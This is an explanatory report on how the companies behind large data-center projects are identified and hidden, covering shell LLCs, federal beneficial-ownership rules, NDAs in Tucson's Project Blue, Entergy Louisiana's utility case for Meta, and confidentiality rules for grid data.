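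Tracing a shell company sometimes takes only a web search. In South Carolina, environmental campaigner Emily Cedzo noticed an unfamiliar company, Maguro Enterprises, asking for permission to pump a large amount of groundwater. She searched the web and found that it had the same address as an existing Google data center, The Washington Post reported.

Reused names and documents can help identify a shell company's owner when addresses do not. In Georgia, a company called Baymare LLC proposed a data center in the industrial park where Facebook already had one. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, thought Baymare was probably Facebook too, because the documents, building sizes and costs were almost the same for both projects. Baymare later transferred the project to Morning Hornet LLC, the company that had negotiated Facebook's first site there in 2018. The Covington News obtained the transfer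 papers through a records request but still described the owner of both companies as unknown, since nobody had confirmed it. Its readers could reasonably have concluded that the owner was Facebook.

The strongest evidence linking a shell company to its parent is an address or officer belonging to the parent. A reused LLC name is nearly as strong once someone has confirmed who used it before. A signatory or an unusual office address is worth checking further, but a shared law firm or registered agent is weak evidence on its own.

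It is also easy to count the same clue several times. If CSC prepares the papers for two LLCs on the same day, the LLCs may share a formation date, a signatory and an agent's address just because both are CSC clients. Similar NDAs may come from one law firm's template. The headquarters address in J5's filing is valuable partly because it does not depend on who prepared the paperwork.

### When the trail leads to the wrong company, or to none

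A correct trace can become outdated. Near Beloit, Wisconsin, Cambrin LLC proposed a 430-acre project called "Project Cornmaze". Data Center Map's *Meta Beloit* attributed it to Meta because details of the application matched Beaver Dam's, though Meta never confirmed this. In May 2026 the developer Panattoni told local officials that it was taking over the project (Oladimeji, 2026, *Panattoni Takes over Meta Platforms-Backed Data Center Plan in southern Wisconsin*). Cambrin's registration doesn't show whether Meta has left or intends to rent the finished buildings from Panattoni.

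Some data centers are planned before they have an end user. Bricker Graydon's *Columbus City Council considers incentives for $300M data center on south side* describes a "speculative build" in Ohio, a data center that a developer plans without a committed tenant. Even complete ownership records for such a project would show only the developer, so a city can truthfully say that it does not know who will use the computers.

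The company that uses a data center may not own it. Meta uses the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, but a joint venture owns it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) reported that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. Meta's role was public, but a tenant that didn't disclose its role in the same arrangement would be hard to detect. Ownership records would mostly show an investment firm, and the lease that names the tenant is normally private.

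A careful company can avoid leaving most of these clues by using a new agent, law firm and LLC for every site. A search that finds no connection to Meta, Google or any other company is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The companies traced above had reused names and people, and articles explaining how reporters caught them may encourage others to stop doing so.

### Federal ownership records

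The Corporate Transparency Act, enacted on January 1, 2021, to curb anonymous shell companies, required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A beneficial owner is a person who owns at least a quarter of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

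After a series of court challenges, the Treasury suspended enforcement of the beneficial ownership reporting requirement against domestic companies on March 2, 2025. On March 26 it exempted them altogether through an interim rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). Only about 20,000 companies, all formed under the law of another country, still had to report. Balloonist, a Delaware LLC, would be exempt because the rule treats it as domestic, even though Wisconsin's register classes it as "foreign".

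The exemption became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN also announced it would delete the information Americans had already submitted. On October 27, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon to overturn both the interim and final rules, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They are also challenging the planned deletion, which they argue would break federal record-keeping rules. Under a separate rule that FinCEN proposed to revise in November, as Newsroom America noted, banks still have to ask many business customers who owns them, but they do not publish the answers.

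Quartz calls the Corporate Transparency Act the main federal tool for finding out who is behind an LLC. Even if fully enforced, the act would have been of little use in Beaver Dam or Piqua. FinCEN's database was open only to law enforcement and certain other authorized users, and the reports in it named individuals rather than parent companies. The act also exempted publicly traded companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries, so an LLC wholly owned by Meta would not have had to report. A victory for the states could help the police investigate money laundering, but a resident trying to identify a data center's owner would still need a clue like the address in J5's Nevada filing.

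## Tucson's Project Blue and the limits on nondisclosure agreements

In Tucson, Arizona, the public learned the prospective end user of a 290-acre data-center campus, code-named "Project Blue", when an official released a county memo by mistake. Anger over the project's secrecy led both the county and the city to limit the NDAs they sign. Reporters also obtained two of the county's agreements, so their terms are known.

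### A county memo names Amazon

Beale Infrastructure, a San Francisco developer, wanted to buy land from Pima County for Project Blue, a data-center campus near the county fairgrounds southeast of Tucson. As the vote on the sale approached in June 2025, Steve Christy and Matt Heinz, two of the county's five elected supervisors, told the Arizona Daily Star that the campus would have eight to ten data centers. An NDA kept them from learning how much water and electricity it would use. They and a third supervisor, Jennifer Allen, said they would not vote for the project until they had full details.

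On June 17, Christy and Heinz joined the chair, Rex Scott, in a 3–2 vote to rezone the land and sell it to Beale, though the board still did not have the end user's name. The head of the local chamber of commerce called the $3.6 billion project the largest in Southern Arizona's history, according to Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider*.

On July 7 the news site AZ Luminaria asked the county for emails and memos containing "Project Blue", "Data Center" and related terms. Two weeks later it published a one-page county document from 2023 that included the sentence "Project Blue is Amazon Web Services (AWS)." AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business. The county administrator, Jan Lesher, said the county should have redacted the name. Her spokesman told the Arizona Daily Star that she hadn't realized some of the records were confidential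 when she emailed them to answer a reporter's questions.

The memo was good evidence of which company wanted the site in 2023 but weaker evidence of who would eventually run it. It described three data centers, according to the Arizona Daily Star, and the plan had since grown a great deal. Amazon said it had no "commitments or agreements in place" to develop Project Blue, which is compatible with the memo because a company can spend years planning to use a campus before it signs anything. Reporters had named Amazon, but by October the county had not confirmed the company's involvement.

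City officials knew little more, although Beale needed Tucson to annex the land so the campus could get water from the city's utility. Mayor Regina Romero had met the project's leaders in 2023, but she told AZ Luminaria in 2025 that she had not known it was a data center or that it was Amazon's. City Manager Tim Thomure said he had no first-hand knowledge of the company. Council member Nikki Lee, whose ward would have included the campus, received a briefing on the draft development agreement in May but could not discuss it publicly until July.

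The city published the project's expected water and power use that month. On August 6 the council voted unanimously not to annex the land. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the secrecy contributed to the decision.

### What the power filing disclosed

Beale continued with the project. Tucson Electric Power (TEP), the private utility that serves the area, had already signed an agreement on July 22 to supply the campus with power. On August 25, TEP asked the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, to approve the agreement.

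The filing provided some of the details that had been missing in June. The Arizona Daily Star reported that it disclosed a data center campus on the same 290 acres that would need 286 MW of power, and possibly another 64 MW, starting in May 2027. Tucson Electric Power (2025) told the commission in a November letter that the campus would reach its full 286 MW by the end of 2028. The customer was Humphrey's Peak Power LLC, an affiliate of Beale. The filing did not identify the end user or a source of cooling water. But at the start of its case, TEP published the kind of megawatt figure that Alliant had redacted in Beaver Dam.

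The 286 MW covered only the first phase, however. Allen had put the whole project's power use at 1.3 gigawatts, more than four times as much. Someone listing large computing sites from commission filings would have recorded the right place and developer but badly underestimated the planned size.

The redactions mostly concerned the terms of the deal. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) says the public docket contained a "substantially redacted" copy of the agreement and no background studies of the project. The dispute centers on Section 3.2, which puts the campus on an existing commission-approved rate but lets TEP and the customer replace that rate "upon mutual agreement". Part of the section is blacked out, and Attorney General Kris Mayes presumes the hidden passage concerns the same power to change the rate. She argues that the commission unlawfully gave its rate-setting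 authority to two private parties.

Tucson Electric Power replies that Arizona law forbids any rate the commission has not approved, so the agreement could not create a secret one. The utility may well be right about the law, but the public cannot check what the hidden passage says. The City of Tucson asked to intervene in the case, which might have let it read the full text, but the commission never responded. The commission approved the agreement 4–1 on December 3, 2025, without an evidentiary hearing, though TEP says its representatives answered questions in public for more than three hours.

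Requests for a rehearing lapsed in January 2026 because the commission did not act on them within 20 days. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) then defended its handling of the agreement, saying it had followed the same procedure it had used for such applications over the years. Mayes sued in February, and her case was still moving ahead in August.

The commission approved enough power for a large campus without knowing who would use the computers, and there may have been no end user to disclose at the time of the vote. Amazon had pulled out, according to three unnamed sources in the Arizona Daily Star's *Amazon pulls out of Tucson data center project*, and Beale was negotiating with Meta. After the vote, a Beale vice president said the company was confident it would "have a customer ready" by the time the data center came online, AZ Luminaria reported in December 2025.

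The campus is now under construction. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports that Beale expects to complete the first phase by the end of 2028. The project's paperwork uses several names. Beale calls the campus the Houghton Road Data Center. Humphrey's Peak Properties LLC agreed to buy the land, Humphrey's Peak Power LLC signed the electricity agreement, and Bobcat Tucson Water LLC owns the wells.

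### What an NDA contains

Pima County signed a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon in 2023 and another in June 2024 with IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company representing the project's financial backers. Both became public through records requests. The text of the Amazon agreement protects an "undisclosed counterparty, as a potential buyer or tenant" without naming it, but the top of the document identifies it as Amazon Web Services.

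The county's procurement director signed the nondisclosure agreement for the whole county, using authority the supervisors had delegated to her office. AZ Luminaria reported in October 2025 that the agreement also barred the county from sharing the end user's name with its own staff unless the law required it. That helps explain how five supervisors could vote on a land sale without knowing which company was behind it.

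Heinz said he was bound by an agreement he had never signed or known about, and he questioned whether that was lawful. County attorneys had told him that a disclosure by anyone in county government could make the county liable, so even a supervisor who was personally free to speak might expose the county to a lawsuit by doing so. In the city, Lee understood that Tucson's NDA applied "across the organization", while another council member, Rocque Perez, said he was under no NDA.

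Amazon's agreement covered "all nonpublic information relating to the company" and anything else a reasonable person would treat as confidential in the circumstances, including the "existence" of a relationship or of discussions about one. The county therefore could not acknowledge that it was talking to Amazon. The 2024 agreement listed formulas, drawings, source code, and cost and real-estate data, among other things. Definitions this broad protect real trade secrets, but they also cover how much water a campus will use.

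The agreements can also be hard to find. In late August 2025, Tucson Spotlight's *Secrecy around Project Blue prompts calls for NDA limits* dated the county's nondisclosure obligations to "at least June 2024". The public learned of the 2023 agreement about a month later.

Amazon's nondisclosure agreement ran for five years, the longest term county policy then allowed, or until the project was complete, whichever came first. It would have expired in 2028, the year Beale hopes to finish the first phase, so Amazon's name could have stayed secret until the computers were almost ready to run. The 2024 agreement was to last 18 months, and either side could extend it.

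If someone requested records, the county had to give Amazon 10 days' notice before releasing confidential information, so the company could ask a court for a protective order blocking the release. Unlike a protective order in a utility case, this one would keep the records from the requester altogether.

### Why records law prevails, and why release still takes time

An NDA binds only the parties that sign it, and a resident who requests a record is not one of them. The resident's right to see the record comes from a statute, so a county cannot cancel it by making a promise to a company. Amazon's agreement allowed the county to release whatever Arizona's records law required.

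The company's real protection comes from exemptions in the law, like the one that kept Mason County's NDAs secret. Arizona's courts allow public bodies to withhold some records in the "best interests of the state". In July 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court ruled that a body relying on this exception must give specific, non-speculative reasons and keep any delay short, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer. That case concerned a city's union negotiations. If courts apply the same test to data centers, a county will probably have to show what harm releasing a name would cause, and signing an NDA won't be enough.

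The 10-day notice is a short delay, but a lawsuit by the company could take much longer. A county worried about paying damages also has a reason to black out more than the law allows and leave the requester to sue.

The longest delay comes before any records request, because nobody can request records about a project they have never heard of. AZ Luminaria needed the name "Project Blue" to search for records, and the public knew little if anything about the project until late spring 2025, about two years after county officials began discussing it. Once the reporters knew what to ask for, they got Amazon's name in two weeks, but only because Lesher sent an unredacted memo.

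### Arguments for and against NDAs

The usual defense of NDAs is that they protect business information from competitors. Thomure wrote on the city's website that they are standard practice for this purpose, though he conceded that they had "constrained fact-sharing". Lee accepted that companies should be able to protect proprietary information but thought this should not extend to water and energy use, which directly affect the public. Beale still went ahead after the city published both figures in July 2025 and TEP published the megawatts in August, though a developer could plausibly argue that such figures help a rival estimate a campus's capacity and how it is cooled.

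Local officials also fear losing the project. Fletcher McCusker, treasurer of the Southern Arizona Chamber, warned supervisors on July 1, 2025 that the operator would "walk" if its name came out before the approvals were complete. Amazon did eventually leave, but the Star's sources said it left because its operations didn't suit air cooling, which Beale adopted after the city refused to annex the site. The secrecy had contributed to that refusal, so the NDA may have helped drive Amazon away. Chaska, Minnesota, kept its developer without signing an NDA.

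Hiding the buyer can also keep down the price of land. A farmer who knows that Amazon wants a field will ask for more money, and the last few owners to sell in a large site can ask for the most. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy while a company is still collecting options from private landowners. Secrecy made little sense for the public in Pima County, where the county was the seller and taxpayers would have lost money if secrecy lowered the price. The county agreed to a price of nearly $21 million without its supervisors knowing who might use the site.

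Securities law gives listed companies another reason for caution. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD restricts them from giving important unpublished information to investors and market professionals before the public, but it exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential. An NDA may therefore reassure a company's lawyers before the company briefs local officials. A company can also comply by releasing the information to everyone at once.

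Developers add that a tenant's plans are the tenant's business. Beale told KGUN 9, a Tucson television station, that it is up to companies entering a market "to announce that for themselves". Eric Bonds, the sociologist who surveyed Virginia's NDAs, counters that officials need a company's name to check how it has behaved elsewhere. Publishing Amazon's name in June 2025 would have helped supervisors judge the plan in front of them, but Amazon had left the project by December, so its record would no longer have told them about the company involved.

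Perhaps the best argument for NDAs is that many early proposals come to nothing. A local official in Beaver Dam told Wisconsin Watch that for months after the NDA there, nobody knew whether the data center would be built. Announcing every inquiry would alarm residents about projects that will never exist. Heinz, who supported Project Blue, thought NDAs were acceptable in early discussions but "cannot continue through the government approval process". That seems right, because the uncertainty that justifies silence in the first months is mostly gone by the time a developer asks for a vote.

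### Pima County's 90-day rule and its gaps

On September 2, 2025, the supervisors voted 4–1 for a policy close to Heinz's position, requiring the county to disclose a project's details at least 90 days before a county public body votes on it. Christy, who cast the vote against, warned that the policy might signal that Pima County was "not open for business", AZ Luminaria reported that month. Tucson adopted its own standard agreement the following winter, according to AZ Luminaria.

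| | Amazon's agreement with Pima County, 2023 | Pima County policy, September 2025 | Tucson's standard agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, or until completion if sooner | 180 days, extendable to two years in total | Three years, unless either side ends it with 30 days' notice |
| What elected officials learn | End user's name withheld even from county personnel | Confidential project reports and a quarterly list of NDAs | Notice of each NDA within 90 days, and quarterly updates |
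| Before a decision | Secrecy continued through the vote on the land sale | Public disclosure at least 90 days before a vote | Confidentiality ends at least 90 days before a public hearing |

Tucson's agreement still requires the city to notify the company of a records request. If the company wants to keep the information private, it has to argue for that in court itself.

When Heinz said in the fall of 2025 that an agreement like Amazon's "can't happen again", the county had already signed another one. Ferguson (2026), in *Another secret data center*, revealed a second proposal, near the town of Sahuarita, covered by an NDA that county staff had signed in early 2025. The new policy did not apply to it because county lawyers had reportedly concluded that the county could not change existing contracts. These older agreements were exceptions to the claim in the AI Now Institute's advocacy guide,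 *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*, that "all NDAs expire" during Pima County's 90-day period.

Records obtained by the Tucson Agenda soon exposed the project, called "Project Gravel". *What is Project Gravel?* (Ferguson, 2026) describes eight proposed buildings on 160 acres. The developer, Idaho-based Sahuarita Holdings LLC, hoped to have them fully operating by 2029. The records did not show how much power or water the buildings would use.

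They also revealed a larger gap in the rule. The developer wants to rely on a 1969 industrial rezoning case, in which a company planned to make lime for nearby mines. If the developer can satisfy the old conditions, county staff could approve the data centers without a vote by the supervisors. The rule, which requires disclosure 90 days before a vote, might then never apply. The project's electrical substation would need a public hearing and a vote, which might trigger the rule. However, it is unclear whether the supervisors could reject a substation that met the county's minimum criteria.

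In September 2026 the supervisors extended the NDA policy to all kinds of land projects, according to AZ Luminaria. They also considered a letter asking companies with older agreements to accept the new terms within 30 days. The county now reviews in detail any project that needs a new or upgraded substation taking power at 115 kilovolts or more. Project Blue will take power at 138 kilovolts, according to Tucson Electric Power's *Data Center Campus Proposal*, so a similar project that needed its own substation would get this review. Later that month the board narrowly approved a 120-day pause on data center projects (Cree, 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*).

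It is too early to tell whether the policy has driven developers away, as Christy predicted. Kunichoff reports that data center proposals multiplied across Southern Arizona in 2026 and that much of the debate moved to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County. Those places have their own governments, so developers may have gone there to avoid Pima County's rules, or they may have found suitable land.

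### Bans elsewhere, and the utilities they leave out

Some governments ban NDAs outright. Big Rapids Township in Michigan prohibits its employees and elected officials from signing them on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. Such a ban removes the need to decide when secrecy should end, and it also covers projects that staff can approve on their own.

State legislatures have moved more slowly. AI Now lists bills in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois that would ban NDAs in economic development projects, none of which had passed when it wrote its guide. Legislators in Wisconsin, New Jersey, Florida and Georgia have also proposed limits. In August 2026, Pennsylvania barred its state agencies from signing NDAs. A ban that covers only state agencies could prevent the kind of confidentiality agreement that OpenAI's partners signed with a Wisconsin agency, but it would not stop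 a township or county from signing one.

Neither Pima County's policy nor Tucson's agreement controls what a utility keeps confidential. The county's new review process lets it ask a utility for information about a project, but the policy cannot make TEP publish a customer's contract.

Utilities also require outsiders to sign NDAs before seeing planning data. AriSEIA, a trade group for Arizona's solar and storage industry, signed one in February 2026 while TEP was preparing its 15-year plan. By mid-August it had received nothing, according to AZ Luminaria (2026). Its director, Autumn Johnson, said the plan was of little use without the underlying data.

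## Louisiana: a utility's contract with Meta before the state commission

Outsiders can learn the most about a utility's dealings with a large customer when the utility needs permission from its state commission. In October 2024 Entergy Louisiana, which serves about 1.1 million customers, asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission for permission to build three gas-fired power plants to supply a single new customer, Laidley LLC. Laidley is one of the Meta companies Hunterbrook came across while tracing the Piqua project. The case, docket U-37425, shows how much customer confidentiality can hide even under close scrutiny.

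### What Entergy published and what it blacked out

Entergy filed its application on October 30, 2024. The next day, it told investors that it had posted the public version on its own site because the filing would not appear on the commission's website until about November 8 (transcript of *ETR Q3 2024 Earnings Call*, 2024). Entergy had good reason to publicize the plants, because utilities earn a regulated profit on what they build.

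The application described 2,262 MW of new plants, a 500-kilovolt transmission line and several substations, all to supply a data center in north Louisiana. Entergy wanted a decision by September 2025. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* reported that the site would employ 300 to 500 people at an average salary of $82,000. Power Magazine reported that the customer had also agreed to pay for 1,500 MW of solar power, with or without storage.

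The public did not learn the third plant's site until February 12, 2025, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Peremptory Exception and Motion to Declare Laidley, LLC and Meta Platforms, LLC* (2025). The site was Killona, in the south of the state and far from the campus, so a power plant's location can be a poor guide to its customer's. By May 2025 the public also knew that the three plants would cost roughly $3.2 billion and that Meta's contract would run for 15 years. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know How Expensive this Gas Project Could Be* adds that a second 15-year contract would last through 2056. These dates imply that the first contract would run from about 2026 to 2041, but not how quickly the campus would increase its use of power.

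Entergy redacted the customer's name, and the campus's expected load in megawatts was also withheld. The public terms of the settlement that ended the case include a minimum monthly charge, an early termination fee, guarantees from Laidley's parent and credit insurance, all without amounts. The public could tell that Meta would have to pay to end the contract early, but not whether the payment would cover the cost of the plants.

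### Meta's name arrives after the deadline to join

The commission published the application in its bulletin on November 8, 2024, and gave anyone interested 10 days to intervene. Meta announced the project in December (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2025), about five weeks after Entergy applied. A group that cared about the project only because it was Meta's would have learned of Meta's involvement after the deadline.

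Five weeks is very short compared with the 20 months that Mason County waited, but Meta, not the commission, chose when to make the announcement. Entergy did not update the docket afterward. In April 2025 the administrative law judge wanted to mention that an Entergy executive's testimony identified Meta as Laidley's parent. Nobody had filed a new public version of the testimony, so in a footnote to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*, she "assumed" that the fact was public because the opponents had mentioned it in their own papers. Months after Meta's announcement, the name was still blacked out in Entergy's original application.

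### Who could read the sealed version

Full copies went to the commission's staff, and to intervenors who had signed confidentiality agreements. The cover letter to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) labels the sealed passages "Highly Sensitive Protected Material" and relies on a commission order from 1992 and two procedural rules. Entergy Louisiana (2024) had used a similar arrangement in an earlier case about making its grid more resilient, offering sealed papers to "reviewing representatives" who had signed an agreement.

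Ten organizations intervened, including Walmart, the Sierra Club, Occidental Chemical and two electric cooperatives. They and the commission's staff sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information. Commissions generally expect an intervenor to have a stake in the outcome, which a foreign verifier might struggle to show.

The public versions of the opponents' expert testimony have gaps. Kunkel testified for two of the opponents, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. In the public copy of *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, the estimated load that the plants would serve, in megawatts, is blacked out. In *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick*, Glick (2025), the Sierra Club's expert, sorted Entergy's answers into public and highly sensitive exhibits. Intervenors' questions can therefore add new facts to both the public record and the sealed one.

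Access to the sealed papers did not help when Entergy itself lacked the information. The Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked for studies showing why Laidley needed a particular amount of power, and Entergy produced none. When asked about jobs, it sent a link to a Meta website. In March 2025 the two groups asked the judge either to bring Laidley and Meta into the case or to dismiss it. Entergy replied that it alone bore the burden of proof, and that the commission could reject its application if it failed to meet that burden.

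The judge sided with Entergy in April. The opponents admitted that they had not tried to subpoena Meta or question its staff under oath, because they did not expect to succeed. So it is unclear how much Meta could have withheld if the opponents had tried.

The commission approved the settlement on August 20, 2025, with one commissioner, Davante Lewis, opposed. According to the meeting transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025), the commission "expressly does not approve" Entergy's contracts with Meta, which Entergy had filed only to justify the plants. The commission kept the right to review the contracts later, but it never had to rule publicly on whether their terms were fair.

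Under the settlement, Entergy will also report Meta's electricity use, peak demand and bills to the commission's staff every year during the contract's original term. Nobody else may see these reports, not even the intervenors who read the sealed application. The reports would be more useful to a verifier than anything in the application, because they will show how much power the campus actually draws.

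Even the sealed record may not have shown who would own the campus. After the vote, opponents asked the commission to investigate Meta's joint venture with Blue Owl, which holds 80% of the Hyperion campus through a company called Beignet Investor LLC. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC* argues that Meta had probably changed the financing before the commissioners voted. If so, they approved power plants for a project whose ownership differed from what the application described.

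Entergy returned in March 2026 with a larger request. IEEFA's *Entergy's Meta-pocalypse* (2026), a presentation by a research institute critical of the deal, counts seven more gas plants for Meta. The legal notice in the Madison Journal mentioned only "a new customer" with a planned facility in northeast Louisiana, so a search of such notices for Meta's name would have missed it. Burgess's testimony (2026) for the same two opponents shows that the parties labeled some of the sealed material "Attorney Eyes Only", which ordinarily keeps papers even from a party's own employees. The commission took up the case in August, less than five months after the application, compared with almost ten months for the first case, so intervenors had about half as long to study the sealed papers.

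### How utilities justify redactions, and how to challenge them

Many states bar utilities from releasing an individual customer's usage without consent. The rule makes sense for households, whose meter readings can show when nobody is home. Contracts with large customers often also promise confidentiality, so a utility that published a data center's load could face a claim from the customer as well as a complaint to the commission.

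Utilities also rely on trade-secret law. It generally protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A contract price fits this definition well. If Walmart knew what Meta paid for power, it could demand similar terms for its stores, and a rival technology company could estimate Meta's running costs. The case for protecting the campus's load is weaker, since Entergy had published the capacity of the plants it was building to serve the campus. In its letter, Entergy justified all the redactions in the August 2025 filing together, saying that disclosure would expose the company and its customers to "a substantial risk of harm". It did not explain what harm disclosing each passage would cause.

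The party that wants secrecy normally has to justify it. This burden is separate from the one Entergy accepted, to prove that its application deserved approval. An intervenor who thinks a utility has hidden too much usually objects to the utility first, then asks the judge to remove the confidential label. The disputed passage stays sealed in the meantime. People outside the case can request the record or ask the commission to unseal it, but they have to make their argument without having read the passage.

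Intervenors are best placed to challenge a redaction, but they have the least need to because they can already read the redacted information. Getting a number published would also take time they could spend fighting the plants. This may be why the group that sued over Beaver Dam's megawatt figures had not seen them.

### What Martin and Peskoe found in 40 cases

Most of these deals attract much less attention than Entergy's. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a Harvard Law School study, reviewed 40 state commission cases about special contracts for data centers. These contracts give one customer its own price and terms instead of the utility's standard rate. The study found that commissions frequently approved them in short orders with little analysis and rarely rejected one. Few or no outside parties took part, so a commission often had little or no evidence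 to weigh against the utility's. Commission staff sometimes raised concerns but often lacked the time to develop them.

Martin and Peskoe also found that commissions "reflexively" granted requests for secrecy. In a Texas case about El Paso Electric, the commission issued its standard protective order without analysis. In a Minnesota case about Xcel Energy, the public order omitted large parts of the contract and of the staff's assessment of it as trade secrets.

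Secrecy discourages people from joining these cases, but Martin and Peskoe suspect money matters more. Lawyers and experts are expensive, and any cost a contract shifts onto other customers reaches them only later, in small amounts on many bills. If Martin and Peskoe are right, unsealing the contracts would not by itself bring in many more intervenors.

The study doesn't report how many of the 40 cases had each problem or how the authors chose them, so it cannot show how common weak scrutiny is. The authors are also advocates who want commissions to stop approving special contracts for data centers. But their account of the incentives is convincing, and it helps explain why Louisiana was different. Entergy wanted approval for plants that could raise everyone's bills, which gave other customers a strong reason to intervene.

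Offering to sign a confidentiality agreement does not always secure the information either. In an Indiana case, Google and Microsoft refused to tell a consumer group how much power they expected to use. The group offered to sign an NDA with each company, but had received neither a draft agreement nor the figures when it filed its testimony in October 2024.

The secrecy can hide costs to the public. Martin and Peskoe write that Duke Energy offered one of its larger customers, which was not a data center, a new contract worth $325 million less to Duke than the old one. Duke's internal documents showed that the company planned to recover the discount from other customers. The documents became public only because a rival power developer sued Duke under antitrust law.

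The paper's preferred remedy is a standard published rate, or tariff, for all data centers. This would let the public see the price and argue about it in an open case. But it could make individual sites harder to find, because fewer data centers would need a case of their own.

### A contract that Kentucky Power disclosed

Kentucky Power, a different utility from the cooperative in Mason County, disclosed a contract with a company called Discover AI LLC in July 2022. The state's attorney general, who represents consumers in commission cases, had asked for the basis of a statement the utility had made about its customers. Kentucky Power (2022) replied with an explanation and attached the contract. A reader can learn from the reply:

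- the customer's legal name;
- its business, which was mining cryptocurrency;
- the capacity it had reserved, 15,000 kilowatts, or 15 MW;
- how much of that the utility could cut off when power was short, 14,900 kilowatts.

The last figure is the uninterrupted supply Kentucky Power had promised the company, only 100 kilowatts. Such a small amount suggests a cryptocurrency mine, because a miner can shut down for a few hours and lose only the income from those hours, whereas a company running online services could hardly accept such terms. The company's name would have misled anyone searching for AI companies, who would have needed the utility's explanation or the interruptible share to avoid counting a cryptocurrency mine as an AI data center.

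Published figures still need checking. In the same reply, Kentucky Power wrote that a second miner, Cyber Innovation Group, had designated 1,000 of its 20,000 kilowatts, "or 95 percent", as interruptible. Since 1,000 is 5% of 20,000, the utility probably meant that 1,000 kilowatts were *not* interruptible.

Discover AI's contract was much smaller than Meta's, and a utility has less to lose by publishing it. But Kentucky Power sought secrecy for its special contract with another cryptocurrency customer, Ebon International. It asked the Kentucky Public Service Commission to approve that contract in October 2022. The commission rejected it in August 2023, finding that it did not protect other customers from Ebon's power costs. In December 2024 the commission still granted the utility's request to keep some of the material secret for five years, or until it orders otherwise. Parts of Ebon's contract,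 which never took effect, could therefore remain sealed until late 2029, although the terms of Discover AI's contract, which did take effect, are public. The same utility and commission handled both contracts, so secrecy can depend largely on whether the utility asks for it.

### Why new power plants reveal a customer's size

A commission will certify a power plant only if the utility shows that the public needs it. When the need comes from one customer, the utility has to show that the customer's demand justifies the plant's capacity. Entergy redacted the demand, but a utility can hardly hide the capacity it is asking permission to build.

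In November 2024, before anyone had named Meta, a reader could have roughly estimated the size of the customer's project from the 2,262 MW capacity of Entergy's plants. Martin and Peskoe note that Meta announced a two-gigawatt campus that December, so the plants' capacity was about 13% higher than Meta's figure.

The method can overestimate or underestimate the load. A utility needs spare capacity in case a plant breaks down, which makes the plants larger than the load. Entergy's plants will also count as resources for all its customers, not only for Meta. But the settlement allows Entergy to buy more capacity from other companies to serve the campus, so the load could be larger than the plants. Someone using this method should look for such purchases and treat the result as a rough estimate of the load.

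There is no such clue when a utility can serve a data center from its existing plants. The Louisiana settlement exempts from certification the substations that Meta is paying for and the lines that will carry power to the campus, including two 30-mile lines at 500 kilovolts. Only the three plants and a separate 60-mile transmission line needed the commission's certificate. If Entergy had had enough spare capacity, it might have connected a very large customer without a certification case.

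Some laws and business arrangements also remove the need for a filing. Mississippi no longer requires its commission to approve contracts between utilities and large customers such as data centers, so there is no approval case in which to intervene. In parts of the country, utilities own only the wires, and independent companies can build power plants without tying them to a particular customer. Some developers want to connect data centers directly to existing nuclear plants. Constellation, the largest owner of American nuclear plants, has argued that a data center supplied this way is not the local utility's customer. If regulators accept that argument, the utility would have no contract with the data center to file.

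## Grid engineering data that federal rules keep from the public

When a utility redacts a data center's contract, it relies mostly on state rules about customers and trade secrets. Federal law also protects critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), but that protection covers equipment, so a utility normally needs another legal ground to withhold a customer's name.

### What counts as CEII

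CEII combines two legal categories with almost identical names. The older one is critical *energy* infrastructure information. FERC's regulations, published online in eCFR's *Information and Requests*, define it as "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about existing or proposed critical infrastructure. "Critical" here means that losing the system or asset would harm security, the economy, or public health or safety. The information must also meet four conditions:

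- It gives details about the production, generation, transportation, transmission or distribution of energy.
- It could be useful to someone planning an attack on critical infrastructure.
- It is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).
- It does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

A substation's wiring diagram could meet all four criteria, but a statement that a new substation will serve a campus in King George County, Virginia, does not meet the last one.

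The newer category, critical *electric* infrastructure information, comes from section 215A of the Federal Power Act. It covers any unclassified information "related to" critical parts of the bulk-power system that a federal agency created or received and that FERC or the Secretary of Energy has designated. The Energy Department's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), excludes local distribution equipment. This exclusion makes little difference for the largest data-center campuses, which generally connect to transmission lines.

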